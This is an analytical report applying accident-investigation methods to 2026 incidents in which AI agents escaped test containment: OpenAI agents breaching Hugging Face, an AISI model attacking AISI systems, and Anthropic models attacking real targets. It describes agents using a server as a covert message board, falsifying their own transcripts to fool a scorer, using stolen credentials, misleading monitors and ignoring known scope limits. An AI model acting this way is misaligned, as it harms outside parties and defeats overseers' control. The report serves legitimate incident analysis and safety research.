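An earlier document supports this claim, which an organization that has just had an accident may make too readily. By July 21, AISI had published *Cheating behaviour in frontier model evaluations*, which reported that every model it had checked sometimes tried to cheat on cybersecurity tests. Models searched the internet for solutions or attacked computers that were not part of the task. In one test, which AISI had mistakenly made impossible to solve, a model ran code on an outside service to try to reach AISI's own systems, and set off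 a security alert. AISI warned that a single attempt of this kind could do significant harm as models became more capable.

The earlier case closely resembled the later one. In both, a persistent model with internet access faced a test that a setup error had made impossible, or made to seem impossible. After the first case, AISI strengthened its own systems, which was reasonable because the model had attacked them, but it doesn't seem to have considered what the next model might do to someone else's systems. AISI could also have learned from the first case to check that each test could be solved as intended, but it listed that check among the changes it was making after the second. AISI's staff had a clear cue in the first case and had written it down, but they drew too narrow a conclusion from it.

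However, the post described models attacking computers, not inventing people to pressure a stranger, and it found no clear trend toward more cheating in more capable models. A reader on July 21 could reasonably have expected agents to go outside the limits of a test without expecting them to do it this way.

AISI also had an outside cue on July 21, when OpenAI announced that its agents had broken into another company's systems during a cybersecurity test. Four days is a short time for a public body to redesign its tests, but adding an instruction or having someone watch the runs would have taken less time. An investigator would want to know whether anyone on the team brought up the announcement before July 25, and who could have delayed the runs if they had.

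### What OpenAI's staff saw before the Hugging Face break-in

OpenAI's agents had broken into Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and data. The agents were taking ExploitGym, a test of whether a model can find and exploit weaknesses in software. OpenAI meant to keep them off the internet and apart from one another, but let them install software through an internal server called Artifactory. Agents worked out how to use that server to leave each other messages and to reach the internet.

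OpenAI's technical report on the incident includes a detailed timeline, but most of the entries record what agents did, and readers can easily mistake them for things the company knew at the time. For example, agents first gained administrator access to Artifactory on June 26, but staff didn't find out until July 5. The table includes only what staff saw.

| Date in 2026 | What staff saw | What they did | What they had yet to learn |
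|---|---|---|---|
| Late May | One team saw an agent using the message board, and some forbidden internet access. | The tests and training went on. | How widely agents were sharing methods |
| June 27 | An alert about agents scanning the internal network. Responders traced it to ExploitGym agents using Artifactory as a message board and a route to other machines. | On-call staff advised that the run did not need to stop. | That agents had gained administrator access the day before |
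| July 5 | After Artifactory failed, responders found that someone had taken administrator control of it. | They took it offline, closed the known holes and resumed tests on July 7. | The leaders handling the incident did not know about the message board. |
| July 17 | Hugging Face had announced a break-in the day before. | OpenAI asked, as a customer, whether its own data was affected. | That its own agents were responsible |
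| July 19 | An alert about unusual use of credentials | Staff began stopping the runs about five and a half hours later. | The connection with Hugging Face, which they found on July 20 |

The announcement on July 16 was a weak cue because many attackers could have broken into Hugging Face. OpenAI's first question was the natural one for a customer to ask. KQED reported that Hugging Face had already detected and stopped the intrusion by itself.

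The observations in May and June were much clearer. Axios' *OpenAI saw warning signs weeks before Hugging Face breach* (2026) uses the phrase "warning signs", which usually deserves suspicion but is more justified here because the responders on June 27 didn't need to know about Hugging Face to understand what they had found. They correctly identified the message board and the agents' route through the network, but disagreed with later critics about how serious their findings were.

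OpenAI has not explained why the responders thought the run could continue. One plausible reason is that ExploitGym asks agents to hack, so an alarm about hacking may have seemed normal. The responders also had no sign yet that anyone outside the company was affected. To apply Reason's substitution test, an investigator would need to know how many similar alerts had come from security tests that spring, and how often staff had stopped a run because of one. If they never had, the advice on June 27 reflected the company's usual practice more than it reflected one person's lapse.

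On July 5, by contrast, the people in charge could stop the tests, and did for about two days, but nobody had told them about the message board that one team had seen in May and another had identified eight days earlier. They fixed what they took to be a vulnerable piece of software. That was a sensible remedy for the problem they saw, but it didn't address agents that had learned to look for such weaknesses and tell one another about them. On July 6, three attempts to reach outside addresses through the rebuilt server failed, which might have reassured anyone who was checking. Just after midnight UTC on July 8, agents reached the internet again.

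The missing information explains only part of the decision to resume. The leaders knew that someone had gained administrator control of a server that was supposed to help keep agents contained. The responders revoked the agents' credentials, so they evidently suspected the agents. That was a good reason to doubt the rest of the containment, even without the message board. How strong a reason it was depends on what else they checked on July 5 and 6 and who was pressing to restart the tests, and OpenAI has published little about either.

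*OpenAI offers straight laced postmortem*, a post on the forum LessWrong, calls the handling of these alerts "a complete and utter failure of security and security culture". It infers that nobody thought the agents' communication was a big deal. This is a guess, and it fits the June 27 decision better than the July 5 one, where the leaders didn't know. But the post also complains that OpenAI's report includes none of its employees' reasoning. That is a serious omission, because without their reasoning nobody outside the company can tell a reasonable misjudgment from indifference.

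The same post points out a difference between two documents that OpenAI published on August 26. In the technical report, OpenAI says that some early signals "could have triggered an earlier response". In a shorter account for general readers, *The Hugging Face incident and the road ahead* (2026), it says that they "should have". "Could have" describes what was possible, and investigators can say that about nearly every accident. By writing "should have", OpenAI claims that staff fell short of some standard, but it doesn't say which. If the company had a written rule in May about agents that reached the internet without permission, a reader could judge the staff by it. If it had none, the fault lies more with whoever should have written one.

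No outsider has independently examined these decisions. METR, a nonprofit that tests AI models, sent two staff members and a researcher from another organization to OpenAI for six days to study the agents. METR's *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (2026) states that their work did not cover the earlier incidents in training or OpenAI's own investigation process.

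OpenAI says its current system for monitoring agents' written reasoning would have alerted the security team more than a day before the agents breached Hugging Face. This claim warrants caution because OpenAI also says it used hindsight during the investigation to make its monitors better at spotting the types of behavior seen in this incident. If the current system includes those improvements, OpenAI has tested it on the incident used to improve it, and the result is weak evidence of how well it would handle an unfamiliar one. Another alert also might not have helped, since staff had already received one on June 27 and let the run continue.

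A change in how staff respond to alerts may matter more. For the most severe alerts, OpenAI now expects responders to pause the activity unless they can establish within 30 minutes that the alarm is false. On June 27 the run continued because nobody saw a need to stop it. Under the new rule, if the alert had counted as severe enough, the run would have stopped unless someone could show that it was safe. The rule doesn't require staff to guess correctly what an ambiguous cue means. The drawback is that sound experiments will sometimes be stopped, and if that happens often, staff may start declaring alarms false too quickly.

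### Why foreseeability matters in California's lawsuit

On November 16, 2026, California sued OpenAI over the Hugging Face break-in and other incidents. *California sues OpenAI for Hugging Face and other incidents* (Smalley, 2026) reports that the state accuses the company of unfair competition and creating a public nuisance. California wants a court order against the practices, repayment of money that people and organizations lost, and penalties of $2,500 per violation. OpenAI replied that the state is singling it out for a problem every major AI laboratory has found.

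The state calls the attack "entirely foreseeable" (quoted in Huo, 2026, *California sues OpenAI over hacking risks*), while OpenAI's technical report describes "a rare and unexpected confluence of events". Courts generally don't hold people responsible for failing to prevent harm that no reasonable person could have anticipated. If the break-in was foreseeable, testing the models this way looks like a risk that OpenAI chose to impose on others rather than bad luck. Each side therefore has a reason to skew the estimate of what was foreseeable in its own favor.

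The state's claim that OpenAI deceived the public depends on whether the company's statements about its safeguards matched what it knew about them. A company can mislead people about a danger without being able to predict the accident that follows.

How foreseeable the attack was also depends on how narrowly one describes it. By late May, some OpenAI employees knew that agents could get past the restrictions, because one team had seen them reach the internet without permission. It was harder to foresee that hundreds of agents would cooperate to break into one particular company. Courts usually ask about the general kind of harm, not the exact path to it, which favors California. But judges and jurors who know the exact path will struggle, like the mock jurors in the flood-precaution experiment, to estimate how likely that kind of harm seemed in June.

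What OpenAI's staff wrote at the time is the evidence least affected by this problem. The state says that OpenAI ignored obvious signs in the weeks before the attack, and the June 27 alert supports this. The complaint also says that OpenAI officials told the attorney general's office the company had lost control of its agents more than 80 times during testing, but this figure is harder to interpret. If staff knew about most of these cases before July, the attack was much easier to foresee. But OpenAI searched the records of millions of runs for misbehavior after the attack, and if most of the cases came from that search, they show how common such failures were, not that anyone knew about them beforehand. The court would need to know when someone recognized each case as well as when it happened.

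The same applies to an episode on May 26, when agents in an unrelated task used exposed Hugging Face credentials to create files on its site. The episode counts as a warning only if someone at OpenAI noticed it before July, even though it now looks like a precursor to what happened that month.

### What companies must report, and what gets lost

AI incident reporting laws could help establish what a company knew and when, but their main purpose is to inform officials about harm. California's Transparency in Frontier Artificial Intelligence Act, which took effect in January 2026, requires large developers to report a "critical safety incident" to the state's Office of Emergency Services within 15 days of discovering it, or within 24 hours if people are in imminent danger of death or serious injury. The definition includes a loss of control that kills or injures someone. It also includes a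 model deceiving its developer to get around controls, but only if the deception shows a materially greater risk of catastrophe and happens outside a test designed to elicit it. It is debatable whether the Hugging Face break-in qualifies.

The European Union's AI Act requires companies that provide the most capable general-purpose models to track and document serious incidents and report them without undue delay. Such incidents include deaths, serious damage to property and major disruption of critical infrastructure. It is less clear how these duties apply to a model that a company uses only internally, as OpenAI did with the one mainly responsible for the attack.

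Both laws depend on the company recognizing that an incident has happened. People who know the outcome then write a summary, and California requires only basic facts such as the date, a short description and the reason the event qualifies. An alert like the one on June 27, which staff investigated and dismissed before anyone was harmed, would probably never be reported. Denmark's aviation law, by contrast, brought in hundreds of reports of minor events, which investigators need to judge how unusual a cue was. The EU's voluntary code of practice also helps by asking signatories to keep their incident documentation for at least five years.

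Lawyers have so far done more than these rules to preserve the evidence. On August 4, three weeks before OpenAI published its technical report, the Iowa Attorney General (2026) wrote to the company about the break-in. Park, writing for Forkast, described the letter as a formal demand by 15 Republican state attorneys general that OpenAI preserve its records. Such a demand can stop a company from deleting its alerts and chat messages, but it can't recover the reasons that on-call staff never wrote down, and by August everyone involved knew the outcome.

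A company could record those reasons with little effort. Whoever decides to let a test continue after an alert, or to launch a model despite a tester's doubts, could write a few lines on what they saw, what they think it means and what would change their mind. The company would have to keep the notes from the many occasions when nothing went wrong, because without them a note written before an accident will look uniquely damning. But a court could order the company to hand the notes over, and staff who expect a prosecutor to read them may write only what sounds cautious, or stop writing them.

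## Reading the records of AI agents: the Hugging Face investigation

OpenAI's on-call staff left few written reasons for their decisions, but the agents they were supervising wrote out theirs at great length. An agent's transcript, the stored record of one run, lists its actions and their results, and often includes its chain of thought, the reasoning a model writes before it acts. Investigators at Cali had to infer what two pilots were thinking from a voice recording, while investigators of an AI agent can start with something much closer to a running commentary.

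Investigators can apply local rationality to an agent without assuming that it has a mind like a person's. They need to know what was in its context (the text available to the model when it chose its next action), what it inferred from that text, and what it was trying to achieve. *Incident Analysis for AI Agents* (Ezell, Roberts-Gaal and Chan, 2025) proposes a similar approach. It divides causes into system factors such as training, contextual factors such as the task and tools, and "cognitive errors" in observing, understanding, deciding or acting. A cognitive error is a visible flaw in what the agent produced, and the term makes no claim about the agent's mental state. Words like "believed" and "wanted" are useful shorthand for describing agents in the same sense. Dekker's complaint about error categories also applies, since "failure of understanding" doesn't explain what the agent misunderstood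 or why, but Ezell and colleagues intend the categories only as hypotheses to check.

An agent's context is easier to recover than a pilot's view of a cockpit, because all of it can be stored. But a model may not use everything in its context, just as a pilot may not look at every instrument. An agent can also lose part of its context. One agent involved in the Hugging Face break-in found messages it had written but did not remember sending, because a reset had erased its context from that period.

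### The records an investigator needs

Ezell and colleagues recommend that developers keep activity logs, system documentation, and details of the tools an agent used. Their example is EchoLeak, a flaw researchers found in Microsoft 365 Copilot that could let hidden instructions in an email make the assistant reveal private data. Nobody could tell from public information whether Copilot mistook the hidden instructions for the user's or recognized them as malicious and followed them anyway. The two explanations call for different remedies, and an investigator would need the logs and the model's reasoning to tell which explanation is correct.

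Public collections of incidents seldom contain such records. In *The Agent Incident Registry*, Kumar, HN and colleagues (2026) catalogued 487 events involving agents, partly because general collections rarely record how a failure happened. *Open Problems in AI Incident Governance* (2026) calls the analysis of AI incidents "nascent".

METR's team for the Hugging Face break-in, which included a researcher from Redwood Research, an AI safety organization, had much more to work with.

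| Record | What it can help establish | What the investigators had |
|---|---|---|
| The agents' instructions | What the agents knew they were allowed to do | The instructions for the ExploitGym hacking test |
| Actions and reasoning | What each agent tried, and its stated reasons | About 1,300 transcripts, most with small gaps |
| Messages between agents | What agents learned from one another | More than 70,000 messages and files |
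| The time of each action | Which agent knew something first | Only approximate start and end times for each run |
| Access to the model | Whether it would act differently in other circumstances | No access to the main model, which OpenAI had deactivated |
| Training history | Where the behavior came from | Nothing, because the agreed questions excluded it |

OpenAI planned for the researchers to spend two days on its premises, then invited them back twice, for six days in all. They began with about 80 transcripts and soon had about 285. Later checks indicated that those 285 covered only about 30 percent of the relevant activity, and OpenAI supplied a much fuller set for the third visit. The researchers learned only then that agents had falsified parts of their own records. They would have missed this if they had published after the first visit.

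### What the agents were trying to do

The Decoder's *After Hugging Face incident, METR urges independent root-cause investigations* gives the first story, in which the agents broke into Hugging Face to steal the answers to a test, but METR's reconstruction of the incident is stranger.

In ExploitGym, each agent had to break into a target program through one specified weakness and retrieve a secret string called a flag. The test's creators estimate that about 30 to 40 percent of the programs can't be broken into that way. One agent worked for hours before concluding that its task was impossible, because the program threw away the output of the faulty code. It noticed that other agents were using the same internal server and left a message there asking for ideas. Within a few hours, more than 50 agents were posting.

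According to a short summary from METR and Redwood Research, the agents found a way to work out the flag for any task in only four hours. They could have passed by submitting those flags, but they believed that an automated scorer would read their transcripts and fail any agent that had obtained its flag by another route. OpenAI wasn't using such a scorer, but the agents had some basis for their belief. Their instructions stated that other methods would fail, and they had read a paper about ExploitGym that seemed to confirm it.

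The agents' behavior over the next few days makes more sense given what they believed, though it will seem absurd to someone who knows that no such scorer was in use. An agent that had already seen its flag called itself "poisoned", because it expected the scorer to find the flag in its transcript. Hundreds of agents therefore looked for ways to deceive the scorer, such as replacing the target programs with easier ones or tampering with the logs. Some ran experiments that would probably ruin their own chances but produce information for the others. One agent with plenty of its computing budget left hesitated before agreeing to run one: "Our own utility maybe already near zero. Sacrifice rational."

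The attack on Hugging Face grew out of this effort. Agents hoped to find records of other ExploitGym runs there, which might reveal how the scorer worked. METR had AI analysts classify the stated motives of 100 agents that joined during the busiest hour. They found that 97 wanted information about the scorer or access to it, 89 wanted solutions or records of other runs, and 25 were at least partly following another agent's assignment. The scorer was the main motive for about 60 percent. The researchers had no time to check these classifications carefully. Many agents had several motives, so the explanation "they wanted the answers" is incomplete but not false. Many also had no clear idea how the attack would help and hoped to find something useful.

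### The agents knew the attack was out of scope

The false belief about the scorer explains what the agents were looking for, but they didn't think they had permission to look for it at Hugging Face. "The user only authorizes target server, not HF infra," one agent wrote. In a sample of 10 to 30 transcripts, METR found that agents often acknowledged their behavior was unintended, and found none that concluded the attack was part of its task. Another agent noted that the attack was outside its intended scope, then continued: "However task impossible, peers doing it. We should continue."

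A few agents did hold back. One recognized the activity as malicious and stayed out of it. Another asked on the message board whether it could use hacked email credentials to request access from a dataset's owner. It dropped the idea after the agent that had first found working Hugging Face credentials objected that this would be social engineering. A search of all the transcripts found between three and six agents that considered alerting a human, but none of them alerted one. Some reasoned that it wasn't their task. Others either saw no way to report the problem and didn't look for one, or treated the message board as the proper authority.

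Under David Marx's scheme for judging people, going ahead with this knowledge would be closer to an intentional violation than to an error. The distinction matters for prevention, whether or not an AI agent can deserve blame. If the agents had misunderstood the limits of their task, clearer instructions might have been enough. Many understood the limits and ignored them, so OpenAI also needed barriers that would work whatever an agent decided. Without the impossible tasks, the agents would have had much less reason to cheat, but they would still have been willing to attack an outside company.

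The other agents' behavior probably also mattered. More than 90 percent of the 533 agents that had been active on the message board for at least four hours before the attack quickly joined in. An OpenAI researcher told METR that the company had trained agents to collaborate in certain cases, so some may have treated requests from other agents as legitimate instructions. The investigators could not pursue this because the agreed scope excluded how the behavior arose in training. It also excluded OpenAI's staff decisions, so the inquiry covers the sharp end of the incident much better than the blunt end.

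### Altered and missing records

Some of these agents falsified parts of their own transcripts, something pilots can't do with a flight data recorder. METR found false records of actions or their results in at least 96 transcripts, about 7 percent of the total. All the cases it found were small, obvious tests, and in their reasoning the agents talked about deceiving the automated scorer, not human investigators. The investigators couldn't rule out other cases, because more skillful alterations would be harder to detect and an earlier search for deception had missed even the obvious ones.

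They tested for missing records by picking 100 messages at random and looking for the agents that wrote them. They traced 93 messages to a specific action and believed six more came from agents in their set. After allowing for gaps within transcripts, they estimated they had a little over 90 percent of the agents' activity on the board.

The missing times were another problem, because a reconstruction has to establish who knew what, and when. The investigators estimated the times from moments when an agent happened to see a clock. They tested this method by hiding known times and estimating them from neighboring ones. The median error was about 12 seconds, and 99.8 percent of estimates were within five minutes. But the test mostly covered stretches with many known times, and its worst estimate was about nine hours off. At least three agents seem to have falsified records before the agent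 whose method was the first to spread, but METR acknowledges that this order may only reflect errors in the estimated times.

### AI analysts that sided with the agents

Most transcripts were far too long for three people to read in six days, and many ran to millions of tokens (the word fragments that models process). The investigators therefore gave most of the reading to AI agents based on OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol, using about $400,000 worth of free computing from the company. The agents produced well over a thousand pages and made some simple mistakes. One left a large amount of data out of a draft chart, and another invented differences between two sets of transcripts.

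A more systematic problem was that the AI analysts "would often uncritically adopt the perspective of the agent" whose transcript they were reading. For example, one agent used stolen credentials to propose a malicious change to a private Hugging Face code repository and described the change as a temporary network diagnostic. The AI analyst's account didn't make clear that this was deceptive. When METR asked a second AI analyst to review the case, it suggested that the first might have been too harsh. It argued that the agent had the other agents' approval and, as far as the agent knew, might have had the owner's too.

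This is roughly the opposite of hindsight bias. The AI analysts adopted the agent's view so completely that they overlooked facts available to the agent, such as that the credentials were stolen. The second story approach could encourage this mistake, because an AI analyst asked why an action made sense will probably produce a reason whether or not a good one exists.

Nobody knows why the analysts were so charitable. GPT-5.6 Sol accounted for about 5 percent of the agents in the attack, so it was partly reviewing copies of itself. METR saw no specific evidence that it lied in its analysis, but wasn't confident it would have detected lies. Changing the analysts' instructions helped somewhat. Future investigators could also use a model from another developer, and ask separately what an agent knew and what its instructions allowed. People would still need to check a random sample, because an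 analyst that minimizes bad behavior will also tend to choose milder examples for them to read.

### The dispute over independence

OpenAI did not pay for the assessment, apart from providing free computing. But it set the dates under investigation, agreed on the seven questions in advance, and could remove any non-public information from the report. It allowed only 30 direct quotations from the agents' reasoning, so the investigators had to paraphrase the rest. Its comments on drafts led to corrections and to changes in emphasis and tone. METR stands by its conclusions and says that OpenAI removed nothing important to them, except where the report notes otherwise. It also admits that its worry about discouraging companies from inviting outsiders in future affected its decisions during drafting and editing.

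Critics argued that the inquiry shouldn't be called independent, since OpenAI also decides whether to invite the investigators again. Others replied that the company had twice given the investigators more time and data when their first access proved inadequate. The critics are right that OpenAI held the power, whereas the NTSB doesn't need an airline's permission to publish its findings. But a company hoping only for good publicity would have had little reason to hand over more than a thousand unredacted transcripts, and the resulting report is hardly flattering.

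According to The Decoder, METR had earlier proposed that outside researchers conducting such investigations should be able to run every model involved, read complete transcripts, interview staff, and search the training data for similar incidents. METR expected a full investigation to take weeks or months. By the end of their third visit to OpenAI, the investigators had nearly complete transcripts and had spoken in some depth with nine of the company's researchers, but they could not run the main model or search its training data. Their findings about what the agents did and wrote are therefore much stronger than any conclusion about where the behavior came from or how common it is.

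### Whether written reasons are the real ones

The account of the agents' motives relies heavily on their chains of thought. Ezell and colleagues warn that these don't always reflect the reasoning that produced an action, and cite 2023 work by Miles Turpin and colleagues. In one of Turpin's experiments, models were given sample questions whose correct answer was always option A. They then chose A more often on new questions, but gave other reasons for their answers and did not mention the pattern. The shoppers who picked the stockings on the far right also gave other reasons for their choice. In 2025, Yanda Chen and colleagues at Anthropic tested newer models trained to reason at length. When these models used a hint to answer a question, they mentioned it less than half the time.

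Training can also teach a model to conceal its reasons. OpenAI researchers found that penalizing a model for thinking about cheating could lead it to hide the cheating. But they had also caught an agent planning, in its chain of thought, to cheat on a programming test. So written reasoning can be good evidence that an agent intended something, but a lack of it is only weak evidence that the agent did not.

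The agents in the Hugging Face case worked hard to falsify the record of their actions but made almost no effort to disguise their reasoning, even though a scorer with the full transcript could have read both. METR suggests this may be because OpenAI tries to avoid training models on their chains of thought. An agent that admits to cheating can still be wrong about why it cheated. The one that wrote "peers doing it" might have continued without any peers, since OpenAI called the main model "highly persistent".

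An agent's actions can support its stated reasons, as a human witness's can. The agent that proposed emailing a dataset's owner wrote that it needed the others' consent, and when one of them objected, it didn't send the email. That is better evidence that the objection mattered than its written reasoning alone would be.

### Finding the step where a run went wrong

Investigators may also want AI to find the moment when a failed run went wrong. Zhang, Yin and colleagues (2025), in *Which Agent Causes Task Failures and When?*, tested this with 184 failures from 127 multi-agent systems. They defined the decisive error as the earliest step whose correction alone would have made the failed run succeed. The best methods identified the responsible agent in 53.5 percent of cases but the decisive step in only 14.2 percent. Naming the agent is easier because, as *A Mechanistic Study of Automated Failure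 Attribution in LLM-based Agentic Systems* (2026) points out, one agent may act many times in a run.

Newer models still have difficulty finding the step where a run went wrong. *LongRCA Bench* (Zhang, Feng and colleagues, 2026) collected 1,140 failed runs averaging 156 steps. Its best method found the exact step in 24.1 percent of them and came within five steps in 37.4 percent. In a set of 200 runs, GPT-5.6 Sol found the exact step 13 to 30 percent of the time, depending on the method. These figures don't measure how often the AI analysts in the Hugging Face inquiry were wrong, because those analysts mostly answered broader questions. But the figures are a good reason to doubt an AI's claim that one message was the turning point.

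People disagree about the decisive step too. When two annotators labeled the same run in *LongRCA Bench*, they chose the same step only 40.3 percent of the time, and 38.1 percent of the pairs of choices were more than 20 steps apart. Part of the reason may be that some failures have no single decisive step. If a failure needed several errors together, as Cook argues most accidents do, correcting any of them would have prevented it, and choosing the earliest is only a convention. Zhang and colleagues also note that the decisive step may not have been recognizable as a mistake when it happened, so finding it doesn't show that the agent or its supervisor should have noticed.

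Knowing the right answer seems to help with the search for causes. In the 2025 experiments, Zhang and colleagues sometimes gave the AI judge the correct answer to the task that the agents had failed. The judge was more accurate with the answer in nine of 12 comparisons. This fits Hopkins's view that hindsight is useful for finding causes.

*Engineering Reliable Coding Agents* (2026) recommends checking the test and its environment before blaming the agent, because a faulty test can make a correct action look wrong. For example, an ExploitGym agent that reported its task impossible would often have been right, but the test would have recorded a failure. The same work recommends a verdict of "unresolved" when the evidence can't distinguish between the plausible causes.

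In *Attributing Agent Failures to Their History Needs an Executed Counterfactual*, Pakhomov and Nijkamp (2026) argue that investigators can't tell from a finished transcript what caused a failure and what merely accompanied it. They cite a catalog of agent failures whose creators found that agents often failed to check their work in successful runs too. Pakhomov and Nijkamp argue that to show an agent acted because of something earlier in its run, investigators should normally restart it from that point with only that detail changed.

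## Replaying AI agents to test why they acted

Nobody can put the Cali pilots back in their cockpit with Tulua still on the map and watch what they do. Even pilots who repeat a flight in a simulator know how the real one ended. Investigators can come much closer with an AI agent by cutting its transcript off at a chosen moment, changing one piece of the text, and letting the model carry on. The restarted model has no memory of what it did after that point the first time. Because a model's output varies between runs, investigators do this many times and count the results, a method known as resampling.

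Resampling can show whether an agent's stated reason for an action, the one it wrote down, influenced the action. An operative reason is one that affects what the agent does, so changing it changes how often the agent acts that way. UK AISI gives the example of an AI that deletes important messages less often when it is told that people are monitoring it. Monitoring probably influences that AI's decisions, whatever explanation it offers.

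### Four methods and their weaknesses

Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of recent cybersecurity incidents* (2026) covers four incidents in which Claude models broke into real systems during cybersecurity tests. Each model had to retrieve a hidden piece of data from a simulated network. The instructions said it had no internet access and didn't specify which systems were in scope, but a configuration error had left the internet accessible. The investigators studied three of the incidents in depth, using four methods.

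| Method | What the investigators did | Main weakness |
|---|---|---|
| Reading the reasoning | Compared the model's written reasons with its actions | A model does not write down everything that influences it. |
| Follow-up questions | Paused the transcript and asked the model about its situation | The wording affects the answer. "What's going on?" often got a different response from "Are you connected to the real internet?" |
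| Resampling | Edited the transcript and counted what the model did next | The edits may look unnatural, and the model may just continue what it had already started. |
| Interpretability | Used tools that translate the model's internal activity into words | One tool can invent things, and the other only scores single words. |

Anthropic trusts the model's written reasoning and answers most, because researchers have the most practice interpreting them. But both depend on the model giving an accurate and honest account of why it acted. Resampling doesn't depend on such an account, and its results did the most to change the company's explanation of the incidents.

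AI graders classified most of the outputs, and the investigators could not check them all. Comparisons between edited and unedited transcripts are more reliable than any single percentage because an overly strict grader will be too strict with both.

### Anthropic changes its explanation

Anthropic first described three of the incidents on July 30, 2026. It said they were closer to operational failures, and that Claude appeared to have attacked real targets because it believed they were part of a simulation. News reports repeated this explanation. According to Axios' *Anthropic's models compromised real-world systems during testing* (2026), Mythos 5 had uploaded a malicious package to a public software repository "believing it was part of a simulation".

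The July explanation had the form of a second story, in which the models' actions made sense given what they believed and the main fault lay in how people had set up the test. The evidence was the models' reasoning, in which they regularly described the internet as simulated.

In September Anthropic wrote that it should not have made such strong claims about what Claude believed based only on what Claude said it believed. It attributed the error to wanting to disclose the incidents quickly. AISI had been more cautious about its own incident. In August, Axios' *Safety testers find more examples of OpenAI, Anthropic models hacking during testing* (2026) reported that AISI's researchers were not yet sure to what extent the agent believed it was in a fictional test.

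Anthropic still thinks, as the July account said, that the incidents would not have happened if the test environments had been isolated as intended. Its mistake was accepting a sympathetic explanation on the word of the agent that had caused the harm. Investigators would be wary of taking a human operator's word, since the operator has an obvious motive to sound reasonable, but it was easier to trust a model that seemed to be thinking aloud.

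### What Mythos 5 wrote and what it did

The Mythos 5 incident worried Anthropic most. Fifteen outside machines installed the malicious package, and Anthropic believes they all belonged to security companies that scan new software. The model then used login details from one of these machines to get into a company's live database.

To find out whether the model could have recognized the real internet, the investigators showed each result it had received during the run to a fresh copy of Mythos 5, without the rest of the transcript. The copies judged that 79 percent of the results probably came from real systems. In its reasoning during the original run, the model had clearly labeled incoming evidence as real in only three cases, or 1 percent. It described 72 percent as part of the simulation and didn't address whether the other 27 percent was real.

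This comparison somewhat exaggerates the model's bias. The fresh copies were asked directly, while the original model mentioned the matter only if it came up. The copies also hadn't read the instruction that there was no internet access, which initially gave the original model good reason to suspect a simulation.

A well-founded suspicion should still weaken as contrary evidence accumulates. Suppose the model starts 99 percent sure that the internet is simulated, then sees seven independent signs, each twice as likely on the real internet as on a simulated one. Together, the signs multiply the odds that the internet is real by 128. The odds of simulated to real therefore go from 99 to 1 to 99 to 128, which makes the real internet slightly more likely.

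Mythos 5, by contrast, became less likely to acknowledge that its actions might affect real systems. The investigators paused the transcript at many points and asked it about this possibility. Shortly after it committed to its plan, it acknowledged the possibility in as many as 88 percent of its answers. The figure had fallen to around 15 percent by about the 250th action, and was close to zero by the time Mythos 5 published the package, more than a thousand actions later.

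The model's belief that the target was fake could have been biased and still have been the reason it attacked. To test this, the investigators replayed the model from just before it committed to its plan, adding signs that the internet was real in some replays and fake in others. With signs that it was real, the share of replays in which the model wrote that the target might be real rose from about 11 percent to 88 percent. Yet it went ahead with the attack in about 45 percent of replays with either kind of sign. If it had been attacking because it thought the target was fake, these doubts should have made it attack less often.

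A blunter edit did change Mythos 5's behavior. When one added line stated that the host was live on the public internet and was not a replica, the model never uploaded the package by its original route, though in 22 percent of replays it looked for a simulated way to do so. Whether the target was real evidently had some effect on its behavior, so the July explanation wasn't entirely false. But the model treated any uncertainty about whether the target was real as permission to proceed. That is closer to what David Marx calls recklessness than to an honest misreading like the one at Three Mile Island.

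Questioning the model directly gave less stable results. When it acknowledged some chance of real harm, the investigators asked why it was continuing. In 56 percent of cases it retracted what it had said and claimed that the environment was certainly simulated. It stopped or limited what it was doing in only 7 percent. In one exchange it first put the probability of a real target at 5 percent, but when asked why it was continuing, it called that figure "a lazy hedge" and lowered it to 1 or 2 percent. It also acknowledged possible harm about twice as often (27 percent versus 13 percent) when told that the operators would not read its answer.

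The interpretability results are even weaker. In 44 of the 234 actions where the model's reasoning described the environment as simulated, one tool translated the model's internal activity as indicating that something was real. This could reflect doubt that was missing from the written reasoning, or the translation could be wrong.

The model's stated reason also misled an automated monitor. When Anthropic later ran one of its monitors on the transcript, the monitor flagged only about 1 percent of Mythos 5's actions because it accepted the model's reasoning that nothing real was at stake. With the reasoning removed, it flagged about 50 percent. The AI analysts in the Hugging Face investigation made a similar mistake when they adopted the perspective of the agents they were reading about.

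### The model that stopped

A second incident involved an unreleased research model about as capable as Mythos 5. Its assigned target shut down automatically partway through the task. The model then spent a long time testing whether the internet it could reach was real, and concluded that this internet was a complete replica. It attacked a neighboring system that it thought was another competitor's target. Eventually it recognized the name of a real company, declared the company out of scope and stopped.

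The model stopped in that transcript, but when the investigators restarted it from the same point and let it take up to ten actions, it stopped in only 5.5 percent of replays. Giving it credit for stopping in the original run would be outcome bias in its favor, because it usually carried on when given the same evidence. Investigators of human accidents often suspect that luck separated a crash from a close call, but they can seldom estimate how much luck mattered.

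The figure doesn't show whether the model would eventually have stopped. If the model had an independent 5.5 percent chance of stopping during every ten further actions, it would have a 43 percent chance of stopping within 100 actions and a 68 percent chance within 200. But if whatever made it continue once would make it continue every time, it might have gone on indefinitely. Anthropic does not know which is closer to the truth.

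Recognizing that the company was real did, however, cause the model to stop. It never stopped when the investigators gave the company a fictitious name, and it always stopped when they inserted a statement that the target was real at the start of its reasoning. Without that statement, the model rarely concluded that the target was real.

The investigators also changed the model's instructions to say that it could end the task without penalty if the environment had failed. When they then restarted the model from the point where it discovered that its target was gone, it gave up within four turns every time. In the fourth incident, an early version of Claude Opus 4.6 had tried to quit after accidentally making its target unreachable. A fault in the test software kept it from quitting, and it tried seven more times during the run. It also broke into outside systems. Neither model had permission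 to attack anyone, but both had an impossible task and no working way to abandon it, which test designers can fix.

The third incident shows that an agent's stated reason can also pass the test. Claude Opus 4.7 attacked a real company with nearly the same name as its fictional target. It recognized that the company was real but wrote that the company was part of the exercise. The table compares the three models.

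| Model | Stated reason | What the investigators changed | What happened |
|---|---|---|---|
| Mythos 5 | It attacked because the internet was simulated. | Added signs that it was real | The model often acknowledged the signs but attacked about as often. |
| Opus 4.7 | It attacked because the company was part of the exercise. | Added a notice that access was not permitted | It engaged the company in about 23 percent of replays, down from 69, and nearly always only read information. |
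| Research model | It stopped because the company was real. | Made the company look fictitious | It never stopped. |

Further evidence that the company was real made almost no difference to Opus 4.7, as its stated reason would predict. That doesn't mean it made its assumption carefully, since it questioned whether it had permission in only 1.5 percent of replays. When the investigators asked whether it was authorized, it said yes in 75 percent of answers, but when they then asked who had authorized it, it always conceded that nobody had. The second question is strongly leading, like "Why didn't you check the second gauge?", so the change in behavior is better evidence than the admission.

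### AISI replays its own incident

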